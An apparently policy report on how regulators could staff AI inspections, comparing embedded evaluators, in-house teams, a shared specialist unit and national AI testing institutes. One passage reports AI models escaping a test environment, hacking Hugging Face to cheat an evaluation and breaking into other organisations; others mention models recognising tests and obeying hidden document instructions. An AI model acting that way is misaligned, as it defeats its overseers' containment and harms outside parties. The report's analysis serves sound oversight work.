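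One early result shows both the value and the limits of this access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using about two and a half full-time staff and some fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. An outsider could hardly have attempted the estimate without internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

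A public inspector could keep the same evidence secret and still use it to order changes, as bank examiners do with the confidential material they read. METR can publish its conclusions or leave, but it can't order changes.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the strongest practical argument for resident evaluators. Testing a finished model just before release misses dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally, and it reveals little about whether the company's monitoring works. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds whoever does the evaluating.

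*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the industry, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Bank examiners grow close to their hosts on the job, whereas some of METR's staff had these ties beforehand. Gyges also suspects that the arrangement is a way to evade oversight, but this evidence doesn't establish that. METR told its readers about the redactions, which a captured evaluator would have had reason to play down. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since METR has access only as long as the company agrees.

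Companies can also decide how far to keep their promises. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, or settled who pays them. It has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes could settle those matters, but if the evaluators still worked for outside organisations, a body with public powers would have to receive their findings and act on them.

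### Who controls the regulator

In the United States, some of the people who act on such findings lost their protection from dismissal in June 2026. Since 1935, the law had allowed Congress to protect members of commissions such as the FTC from dismissal except for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court ended this protection for FTC commissioners by six votes to three. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses it must answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will. On this view, an elected president is accountable for what regulators do. The dissenting justices replied that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

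The Congressional Research Service expects the reasoning to apply to dozens of similar agencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, has comparable protections that now look insecure. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that President Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of agencies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products. The Federal Reserve is the main exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection on the same day. The lending assistant could therefore fall under two regulators, with the president able to freely dismiss the leaders of only one.

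The ruling doesn't directly affect engineers and examiners, although the Court left open what happens to lower officials, and the Congressional Research Service sees possible consequences for civil-service protections. The more immediate risk is to how their findings are used. Commissioners decide whether to sue a company or publish a damaging report, and a company with friends in the White House could now seek to have a case dropped without ever approaching the inspectors. Congress could require a larger majority for commission decisions, which on most commissions would require the vote of a minority-party member. That would make it harder for one party to control the commission, but it would slow inspections and could block enforcement altogether.

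NHTSA never had this kind of protection because it is part of the Department of Transportation. Its specialists lost their jobs in 2025 without the Court's involvement.

### In-house hiring and the six tests

In-house teams have the most legal authority. Their members can demand records, order repairs and pass evidence to the regulator's own lawyers, which neither METR nor a consultant can do alone. Regulators don't always use these powers in time, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed. A regulator's own staff can inspect everything the supervised company holds, but hiring them doesn't give the regulator access to an outside developer's model.

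The skills inspectors need depend on the job. Regulators can probably recruit engineers and statisticians to repeat a bank's tests and find the mistakes. They are much less likely to keep people who can judge whether an advanced model would help with a weapon, because those people are scarce and expensive.

A team already in post can start work the day a complaint arrives, while a regulator that begins hiring after the complaint may wait most of a year. Continuity also depends on steady staffing. In-house staff remember past faults and keep the tests that found them, but a small team can lose that knowledge when one person resigns, and a government can eliminate it quickly by cutting the team.

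Independence is the hardest to judge, because both companies and political leaders can put pressure on officials. Salaried officials don't depend on the company for their income, but some will hope to work there later, and resident examiners may come to share the company's views. Political leaders can overrule or dismiss officials, and since *Slaughter* that has become easier at many American commissions. Publishing the main findings of each inspection on a fixed schedule would help against both pressures, because commissioners would have to explain in public why they had not acted on a serious fault.

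## Setting up a specialist unit that regulators share

A regulator can't predict when it will need AI inspectors, so if it hires its own, it either pays people to wait or runs short. Ten regulators are unlikely to all need help at once, so one team serving all of them can be much smaller than ten separate teams. Deciding who pays for the team and whom it helps first is harder than calculating the saving, as governments found when they set up shared units of digital specialists.

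### How many people pooling saves

In the ten-regulator example, each regulator needs a team of four for three months, twice a year. On average, one regulator therefore has half an inspection under way (2 × 0.25), and all ten together have five. Suppose requests arrive at random and every inspection starts at once. The number under way at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. The probability of exactly k inspections is

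mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

where m is the average, e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k.

For one regulator, m is 0.5. The chance that no inspection is under way is 60.7%, the chance of one is 30.3% and the chance of two is 7.6%. One team is therefore enough 91.0% of the time, and two teams are enough 98.6% of the time. A regulator that wants enough people at least 95% of the time needs two teams, or eight people. Ten regulators that each do this employ 80 people.

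For the shared unit, m is 5. The chance of eight or fewer inspections is 93.2%, just short of the target, and the chance of nine or fewer is 96.8%, so the unit needs nine teams, or 36 people.

| Arrangement | Teams | People | Chance of having enough teams | Share of time people are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator alone | 2 | 8 | 98.6% | 25% |
| Ten regulators, each alone | 20 | 80 | 98.6% for each, 86.5% for all ten at once | 25% |
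| Shared unit | 9 | 36 | 96.8% | 56% |

The 95% target makes pooling look especially good because one team per regulator just misses it. If the regulators accepted 91%, they would need only 40 people between them, compared with 32 for a shared unit with eight teams. But with one team each, at least one of the ten regulators would be short of people 61% of the time, often while another regulator's team was idle.

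The calculation also treats all four members of a team as equally useful in every sector. That is roughly true of the engineer, the adversarial tester and the statistician, but the lending law expert would be little use in inspecting a heart monitor. This is a reason to pool only the technical staff and leave sector experts with their own regulators.

### When all ten ask at once

The formula doesn't cover a week when all ten regulators ask for an inspection because their industries have adopted the same new model.

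On average, five of the unit's nine teams are already busy, so four of the ten new inspections can start and six have to wait. The last one waits about three months, even if no other work arrives. To take on all ten and still have a 95% chance of covering its ordinary work, the unit would need 19 teams, or 76 people, almost as many as the separate regulators employed. Separate regulators with two teams each would cope better in that week, because each could start its extra inspection unless both its teams were already busy, which happens 9% of the time.

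One advantage of the shared unit in such a rush is that it can reuse work across the ten inspections. Each inspection takes four people twelve weeks, so all ten take 480 person-weeks. Four of the twelve weeks go to building the tests. If the unit builds them once and reuses them, it saves 144 person-weeks, or 30% of the total. That estimate is optimistic, since engineers would have to adapt the tests to each product, but ten separate regulators would save nothing unless they had already agreed to share tests. The unit could save more if an AI testing institute had already examined the model.

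Paying 76 people to be ready for a rare surge in demand would be wasteful. It makes more sense to staff the unit for ordinary demand, keep a list of outside specialists for emergencies, and decide in advance which regulator gets help first.

### The hub British regulators asked for

British regulators have said they want to pool expertise. The main evidence is *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), which The Alan Turing Institute produced for the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy team. It draws on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. A working group of regulators, convened by the data protection authority, advised the researchers throughout.

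The interviewees described gaps in knowledge and skills, poor coordination, difficulty changing how their organisations worked, and a lack of money. They struggled to attract and keep skilled staff. They wanted shared training and tools, a common vocabulary, and a map showing where industries use AI, what the risks are and where the rules have gaps. Some regulators already met in joint forums, but their coverage was incomplete and they had no reliable funding.

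The researchers proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, hosted by a politically independent and neutral body with an established reputation in AI. Regulators would join voluntarily but have strong incentives to take part. The hub would have to be useful to small regulators as well as large ones, and it would build on existing forums because the researchers thought the field was already crowded.

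The hub would have trained people, built tools, mapped risks and helped regulators share staff, but the proposal did not include examining companies' systems. The research involved asking regulators whether they would like help, which few would refuse, and the description of the ideal host fits the Alan Turing Institute rather well. Because joining would have been voluntary, regulators that hadn't noticed AI spreading through their industries would have had the least reason to join, though they had the most to gain.

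### What the government did instead

The government cited the study in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, as Thomas and Krook of the Alan Turing Institute point out in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean*. But it placed the central function inside government, not in an independent institution. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it had recruited a team to monitor AI risks across the economy and promised a steering committee of officials and regulators by spring 2024. Neither the team nor the committee would carry out inspections. The department also announced £10 million to help regulators develop skills and tools, conceding that some were less prepared than others.

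Thomas and Krook welcomed the £10 million but said regulators would need more. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee called it "clearly insufficient", according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman* (2024). If a specialist costs £125,000 a year, including pension, equipment and office space, £10 million pays for 80 person-years, or two specialists for one year at each of forty regulators. The same money would run the 36-person shared unit for a little over two years, after which the unit would need another £4.5 million a year.

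The department was also slow to distribute the money. According to a later written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks British parliamentary business, it was still designing a way to allocate the money and planned to spread it over two financial years. By October 2025 the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), which the government set up to clear regulatory obstacles to new technology, had awarded £3.6 million that year through an AI Capability Fund, possibly out of the same £10 million.

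Much of the recent spending has had little to do with inspection. The UK government's September 2025 press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, announced £2.7 million to build regulators' capability in AI. Its examples included an AI tool to help the energy regulator approve infrastructure faster and another to help the aviation regulator analyse accident reports. Only the nuclear regulator's project, on the industry's use of AI to manage dangerous waste, was close to overseeing other people's AI. Faster approvals are easier for ministers to publicise than inspections, which may find nothing wrong. Aitken and colleagues had distinguished between regulating AI and using AI to regulate, and wanted the government to support both.

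The central function has since become less prominent. When a parliamentarian asked how the government was coordinating AI regulation, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to cooperation among regulators and a proposed "AI Growth Lab" for supervised trials, but did not mention the function (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Later that month the department wrote to 19 regulators asking them to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament.

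### Thirty applications and four signatures

The AI and Digital Hub was the nearest thing to a shared unit that came out of this period. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct regulators, ran it as a one-year pilot from April 2024. The hub gave free, informal advice to companies whose products fell under at least two of these regulators.

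The service received 30 applications, gave full answers to nine and some help to 11 more, according to the forum's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). The target was to answer within 56 days, but the full answers took between 93 and 169 days. Set-up and delivery together cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each company that got any help. That overstates what a permanent service would cost, because it includes one-off work and a marketing campaign.

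Part of the delay arose because every regulator involved had to sign off each answer, and the four had different procedures and tolerated different amounts of legal risk. Applicants also took time to work out what they were asking, and some of the regulators' guidance was unfinished. One regulator led the drafting of each answer, and directors from all four met every fortnight to settle disputes. Evaluators hired by the DRCF praised this structure and recommended a modest expansion. The forum has since launched a successor built around particular themes, and it is preparing an online library of digital rules with £800,000 from the Regulatory Innovation Office.

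The hub's staff were policy and legal specialists answering questions from willing companies, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether regulators can share testers. It does show that joint approval can cause long delays, since even the fastest full answer took longer than the twelve weeks allowed for an entire inspection in the ten-regulator example. A shared inspection unit could avoid much of this delay by approving its own technical findings. The head of the unit would sign the statement that changing the applicant's name altered 40 of 500 recommendations, and each regulator would decide separately whether this broke its own rules.

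### Digital units that served whole governments

Governments have more experience of sharing software engineers than AI inspectors. The UK set up the Government Digital Service in 2011 to improve public services online. The government funded it centrally, and departments needed central approval for larger digital projects, so they couldn't easily ignore it. It has outlasted several governments and reorganisations. In July 2024, DSIT took over responsibility for it, along with the government's data office and AI incubator (National Audit Office, 2025).

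The United States created two units in 2014. The General Services Administration, which buys buildings, technology and supplies for federal agencies, set up 18F. Agencies chose whether to hire it and paid by the hour. The White House's budget office ran the US Digital Service, which was partly funded by Congress and chose its own priorities.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed managers of the projects that 18F and the Digital Service had worked on by August 2015. In *Digital Service Programs* (2016) it reported that 23 of the 26 who answered about 18F were satisfied, as were all nine who answered about the Digital Service. But neither unit had fully measured its results, so GAO couldn't tell how much good the work had done. In 2024 the budget office was still declining to set the overall goals that GAO had asked for. Client satisfaction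 would be an even poorer measure of an inspection unit's work, because a regulator may be pleased with a quick, tidy inspection that missed a fault.

18F also failed to cover its costs through hourly fees, as it was supposed to. By June 2016 it had spent $31.66 million more than it had earned, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). The inspectors blamed managers' repeated overestimates of revenue, rapid hiring (from 33 people to 201 in two years) and the 52% of staff time that 18F couldn't bill to anyone. GSA's leaders replied that many new programmes lose money at first.

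In the first nine months of the 2016 financial year, 18F spent $1.49 for every dollar it earned. Unbilled time can't fully explain the loss, because 18F's pricing model already assumed that staff would bill only 50 to 53% of their hours, and they billed 48%. Managers had set prices low to avoid discouraging demand, and higher prices might have closed the gap or driven clients away. GSA's inspector general still listed cost recovery as a challenge for 18F's parent organisation in late 2023 (Government Executive, 2023).

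GSA had chosen this source of money partly to keep the programme going from one administration to the next. That worked until 2025. The US Digital Service ran on public money instead of fees, and in January President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for a cost-cutting campaign. GSA closed 18F in March despite its fee income.

### Fees or a grant

An inspection unit would have more trouble with fees than 18F did. In the ten-regulator example, the unit's 36 people are busy only 56% of the time, which leaves them free to start new work promptly. Each inspection takes one person-year, which costs £125,000, but the unit would have to charge £225,000 for each of its 20 inspections a year to cover its full costs. A small regulator might well decide that none of its AI problems justified that fee.

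Charging regulators for each inspection forces the unit to offer something they want, and a grant removes some of that pressure. A grant also lets one minister or committee shut the unit down. A fixed annual subscription, with larger regulators paying more, looks like the best compromise. Regulators would pay the same however many inspections they requested, so cost would not deter them from requesting another. Where a regulator is funded by the companies it oversees, those companies would pay for the capacity to inspect them but would not choose the inspectors.

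The subscription should come with a standing agreement. At 18F, an agreement with a client took between 35 and 65 days, and staff had often started work before anybody signed it. An inspection unit couldn't work this way, because inspectors can't wait two months in an emergency, and evidence they gather without proper authority may be useless in court.

### Voluntary or compulsory use

Requiring regulators to use the unit would give it steady work and bring in those that don't know they need it, but American experience suggests that a requirement doesn't guarantee use. Federal agencies that modernise their payroll, accounting, grants or cybersecurity systems have to pick from approved shared services unless they can justify buying their own. GAO's *Federal Shared Services* (2026) found that take-up has varied widely between these functions. Agencies had trouble finding services that met both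 their operational needs and their legal requirements. Several posts responsible for the programme were vacant, and nobody had comprehensive data on how well the services worked.

If standard payroll services don't fit every agency, a standard inspection won't fit every regulator. A softer rule would require each regulator to use the unit for advanced AI or publish its reasons for not doing so. A regulator with a strong technical team could easily explain its choice, while one with no technical staff and no plans to ask for help would have to say so publicly.

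### Who goes first

With 36 people, the unit will sometimes have to make a regulator wait. If it serves whoever asks first, a minor complaint about a chatbot could delay an inspection of a medical device. If the largest subscribers decide, the banking supervisor's requests will usually come first. The US Digital Service ranked projects by how much good they would do for the people in greatest need, then by cost-effectiveness, then by whether other agencies could reuse the result (*2016 Report to Congress*).

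An inspection unit could adapt those criteria by putting severe and irreversible harm first, then the number of people exposed, then the value of the tests to other regulators. The head of the unit could apply them to each case, and a board of regulators could review the choices every few months. The regulators would also need to reserve some of the unit's time for small members, whose cases may rarely rank highest.

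### Where the unit sits

A ministry can supply money and office space quickly. DSIT's AI staff, including those at the country's new AI testing institute, grew from about 20 to more than 160 during 2023. But the same department promotes the AI industry, and inspectors inside it might hesitate to embarrass a company the minister had praised. A unit inside one regulator could use that regulator's powers, but the other nine regulators would suspect it of putting its host first. An independent institution would be the most neutral, as Aitken and colleagues wanted, but Parliament or Congress would have to give it any powers it needed.

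Regulators should share only one inspection unit, wherever it sits. According to MeriTalk's report on a 2021 GAO audit, the US Digital Service and 18F coordinated on projects and recruitment but published similar guidance on the same subjects because neither had an agreed way to check what the other was writing. Two inspection units could also test the same model differently and give regulators conflicting results, which would be worse than duplication.

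### A shared unit under the six tests

The best reason to share a unit is that its specialists can build more skill. An adversarial tester who would have too little to do at one regulator could work on inspections most of the year and compare systems from several industries. The unit could also offer expert colleagues and a technical career, which a regulator with one AI engineer can't. It would know less about each industry than the sector regulator, which has to supply that knowledge.

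The unit could start work faster than a regulator that has to hire, but probably not as fast as one whose own team is free. Its speed would depend largely on keeping approvals simple and on requests not arriving all at once.

A shared unit can keep the tests and records from every inspection in one place, so losing one specialist does less damage than it would in a team of four. Turnover still depends on the employment terms. 18F filled 93% of its posts with temporary appointments of at most four years, which helped it recruit quickly but guaranteed that people would keep leaving. Pooling also concentrates political risk, because one budget decision can remove the inspectors of ten regulators at once.

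A shared unit should be fairly independent of companies if regulators fund it, and specialists who move between industries have less time to grow close to any one firm. But a unit that depends on its members' goodwill may hesitate to tell a regulator that a company the regulator favours has failed. Every member would also rely on the same assurances, so a false one could mislead them all. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that officials had misled other agencies about the standards met by Login.gov, a shared sign-in service that 18F had helped to develop, according to Government Executive. Regulators should therefore have outsiders regularly recheck a sample of the unit's work.

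The unit depends on the regulators it serves for access and legal authority. Its engineers have no right of their own to enter a bank or demand its logs. The banking supervisor would have to appoint them as its own inspectors, if its law allows that, or ask for the records itself and pass them on. Confidentiality rules may then stop the engineers from telling the hospital regulator about a flaw found at the bank, even if a hospital uses the same model. The regulators could end up duplicating work, which the unit was created to prevent. Legislators could fix this by letting the unit act for any member regulator and share safety findings with all of them.

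## Using a national AI testing institute to serve sector regulators

Britain, the United States and the European Union already have AI testing institutes that closely resemble a shared unit, but governments created them for other purposes. The British and American institutes mainly inform their governments about dangerous AI abilities, and the European one enforces the AI Act against developers. The help a banking or medicines regulator can get from them varies a great deal.

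### Three institutes in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of DSIT, the science and technology ministry. It started with £100 million in funding, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it work like "great startups within government". At least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025. The institute still relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

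The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently changed its name again because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." It is part of the Commerce Department and relies on developers' goodwill. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, that budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

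The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that can compel developers to cooperate. Its fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff (Fortune, 2026). A company that builds on somebody else's model, like the bank with its lending assistant, can use a dedicated channel to report a developer it suspects of breaking the rules.

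The Office has few people to use these powers. At the end of July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave a slightly higher count. She told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit and most of those with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. By Stein and colleagues' ranges, fully evaluating one model takes between about 4 and 36 person-years, so 36 people who did nothing else could evaluate between one and nine models a year.

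Eight think tanks and dozens of experts signed an open letter asking the Commission for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech AI site. The think tank Pour Demain had already recommended at least 160, so the letter probably repeats that estimate rather than independently confirming it. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 new posts in 2027, split between the safety and compliance units. That would bring the two units from 71 people to about 111.

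| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science and technology ministry | Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | European Commission |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million, by a 2025 count |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory since August 2026 |
| Duty to help sector regulators | None apparent | None apparent | Yes, with deadlines for some requests |

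### What a model test can tell a bank supervisor

A supervisor worried about hackers needs to know how quickly an attacker with the latest model can turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack, and how quickly each bank installs the fix. Suppose the attacker needs two days and one bank takes forty. That bank is exposed for 38 days with each new flaw, and the supervisor can tell it to install fixes faster or to disconnect the old system in the meantime. A national testing institute can measure the attacker's time once for all bank supervisors, but it can't measure the bank's time, because that depends on the bank's own software, staff and approval rules.

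The same limit applies to the lending assistant. An institute can report how often the model follows an instruction hidden in a document, but not whether the bank's software removes such instructions before the model reads a payslip.

Regulators should be most careful with results that show no danger. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts to break into a test network. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 5% of such tests (0.74 to the tenth power). With a hundred attempts, a model that succeeds about 3% of the time would have the same chance of failing them all. The regulator therefore needs to know how many attempts the evaluators made, what tools they gave the model, why they stopped, and whether the model might have recognised the test.

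Developers rarely disclose the choices behind their safety tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that even with full access to a model, the AI Office may not see how its developer decided what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, so that companies have to disclose them but remain free to make them differently. Disclosure wouldn't make a weak test stronger, but a regulator could see, for example, that one developer stopped after ten attempts and another after a thousand. Testing institutes could usefully disclose the same choices in their own reports.

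An institute also chooses its tests to address national dangers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Act's extra rules for the most advanced models cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A medicines regulator may care more about whether a model confuses milligrams with micrograms, but the institute probably won't test for that unless the regulator can add it to the institute's list. One solution would be to reserve a fixed share of the institute's time for sector regulators' questions. A tenth of the British institute's budget would be about $8 million a year, nearly as much as CAISSI's entire budget.

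Sector regulators have a good reason to leave hacking tests to an institute. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation, Stan reports. Days later Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune. A medicines regulator that ran the same tests on its office network would be taking a serious risk, since even the companies that built these models couldn't contain them.

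### Bank supervisors and Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but kept it from the general public. Cybersecurity experts saw it as a serious challenge for banks, many of which run old software, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

Asking banks about their ageing systems was a sensible first step for supervisors, and they didn't need anyone's permission to do it. But to learn what Mythos could do, they depended on Anthropic or the testers it had given access. Global News describes supervisors questioning banks but doesn't mention any supervisor receiving test results. Without results, a supervisor can ask a bank for a list of its old systems but can't tell it which ones to fix first.

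Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández notes. ENISA supports the Commission but doesn't supervise banks, so any findings would still have had to reach the banking authorities. Virkkunen pointed out that model access would become mandatory only in August. For almost four months after the release, the AI Office could request access to Mythos but could not require it.

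A serious fault in a model that banks themselves use could be even more urgent. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms relied on OpenAI's models, so many supervisors would want the same test results in the same week. One institute could save them a lot of time if it had already tested the model and knew whom to call.

The United States has since created a way to test some models before release. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), if a model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty days is enough time to warn banks, but secrecy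 could make that harder. A large bank might become a trusted partner and start using the model before its supervisor had seen any test results, particularly if few of the supervisor's staff had security clearance.

A bank supervisor could act on a single unclassified sentence, such as "assume that attackers can exploit a published flaw within two days", without needing the classified details. An institute could write that sentence on the day it finished testing and send it to every financial regulator at once.

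### Deadlines for helping other regulators

The EU has gone furthest in requiring its institute to respond to other regulators' requests. The European Commission's *Article 75*, the text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, contains something close to a service agreement. If the developer behind the lending assistant refuses to give the banking supervisor information about its model, and the supervisor can't finish its investigation despite all appropriate efforts, the supervisor can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then enforce access to the missing information and, within 30 days, supply whatever it considers relevant.

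The 30-day procedure gives a national supervisor a way around the limits of its power over the bank. It isn't fast, since the supervisor has to try on its own first, and 30 days is more than a third of the twelve weeks allowed for an entire inspection in the ten-regulator example. The supervisor can keep testing the assistant from the outside while it waits. The procedure also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that judge people's creditworthiness, but the rules for them don't apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028, according to Politis. Supervisors will probably have little use for the procedure before then.

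A national authority that suspects a product overseen by the AI Office of breaking the rules can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If such a deadline had applied to a request made on the day Anthropic released Mythos, the answer might not have come until early August.

A broader provision, Article 88, lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model developers when the authorities need this to do their own work under the Act, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. They can also call on a panel of independent scientists. But a bank supervisor worried about hackers is usually enforcing banking law, so it probably couldn't rely on Article 88 in a case like Mythos. European legislators could fix this by letting any financial, health or transport regulator ask for an existing test result, whichever law it is enforcing.

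National authorities also need enough skill to use these rights. Staff at the banking supervisor, for example, have to identify what information is missing, such as the date of the last model update, and explain why it matters. If they ask for "all relevant safety information", clarifying the request could take up most of the 30 days. The Commission warns that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities adequate resources.

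The Office's other work will compete with such requests. Mätzler reports that its first formal requests for information, in August, included extra questions for the makers of the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed since. The Hugging Face attack was an awkward case because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting.

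Three think tanks, including Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in November urging the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. All three campaign for stricter AI rules, but a sector regulator would run into the same gap. If the AI Office passes on a developer's own figures, the banking supervisor receives them within 30 days without knowing whether they are true.

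The British and American institutes seem to have no comparable duty to help sector regulators. A written agreement could create one without new legislation. It would need to name the people at each regulator who receive urgent findings, set a deadline for sending them, and allot each regulator a number of days of the institute's help each year. It should also require the institute to say when it hasn't tested the version of an AI system an industry is using. Such an agreement couldn't force a developer to cooperate, so the regulator should ask for the institute's existing results before relying on new tests.

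### CAISSI and the White House

In April 2026 CAISSI got a new director, who lost the job within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has since also served as its acting director. CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why, ABC News reports.

The White House was becoming more involved at the same time. In about April, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI: Michael Kratsios, head of the science and technology policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing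 agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The government's stated reason for the move is coordination: a White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. This is plausible, since CAISSI helps test models before release and its results are of little use if they arrive after the decision. Some supporters also hope the move will bring the centre more prominence and money.

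Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions affecting cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. No published account shows that anyone has changed a finding, but when CAISI stopped publishing, outsiders lost their best chance of noticing such changes. The need for coordination doesn't explain the halt either, because an agency can brief the White House and publish on the same day. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

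The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the car safety regulator, NHTSA, which crashes cars into walls, measures the effect on dummies and shares the data with the public. Anyone can check whether NHTSA's ratings match its data. A bank supervisor could use a published CAISSI report in the same way, without an agreement or permission. Now it depends on someone in Washington passing the results on. Since *Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss FTC commissioners, so in a consumer case the testers and the regulator receiving their findings could both answer to the White House.

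Executive Order 14409 raises a related concern because it has the director of the National Security Agency both set the standards for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that no one outside the government can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money because their long-term government contracts limit outside work. Using them would add time and cost, but the centres the Federation names already have secure buildings and technical staff. They would still depend on government money, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

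OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. More staff would help the centre, but OpenAI also stands to gain from a federal tester whose approval it can cite. A larger budget would make CAISI more independent only if it came with published findings and a director whom the administration couldn't easily remove.

### Which institute would help a regulator most

The British institute is probably the most skilled of the three, because it has had the most money and the most freedom to hire. But it can't compel developers to give it access, so working with it doesn't give a sector regulator that power either. Relying on voluntary access may also make the institute less independent, since evaluators who need a developer's permission to test its next model have a reason to be lenient about the current one. The institute could reduce this pressure by publishing which developers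 gave it access and which refused, so that refusing would at least embarrass a company.

The AI Office has the legal authority and access that the British institute lacks, but far fewer people than campaigners say it needs. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams would combine employee-level access like METR's with the power to order changes, but placing three people at each of five companies would take 15 of the 36 staff.

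The Office is also exposed to politics because it belongs to the Commission, whose leaders have to weigh safety against competitiveness. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who wanted more than 200 people working on the Act, said this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

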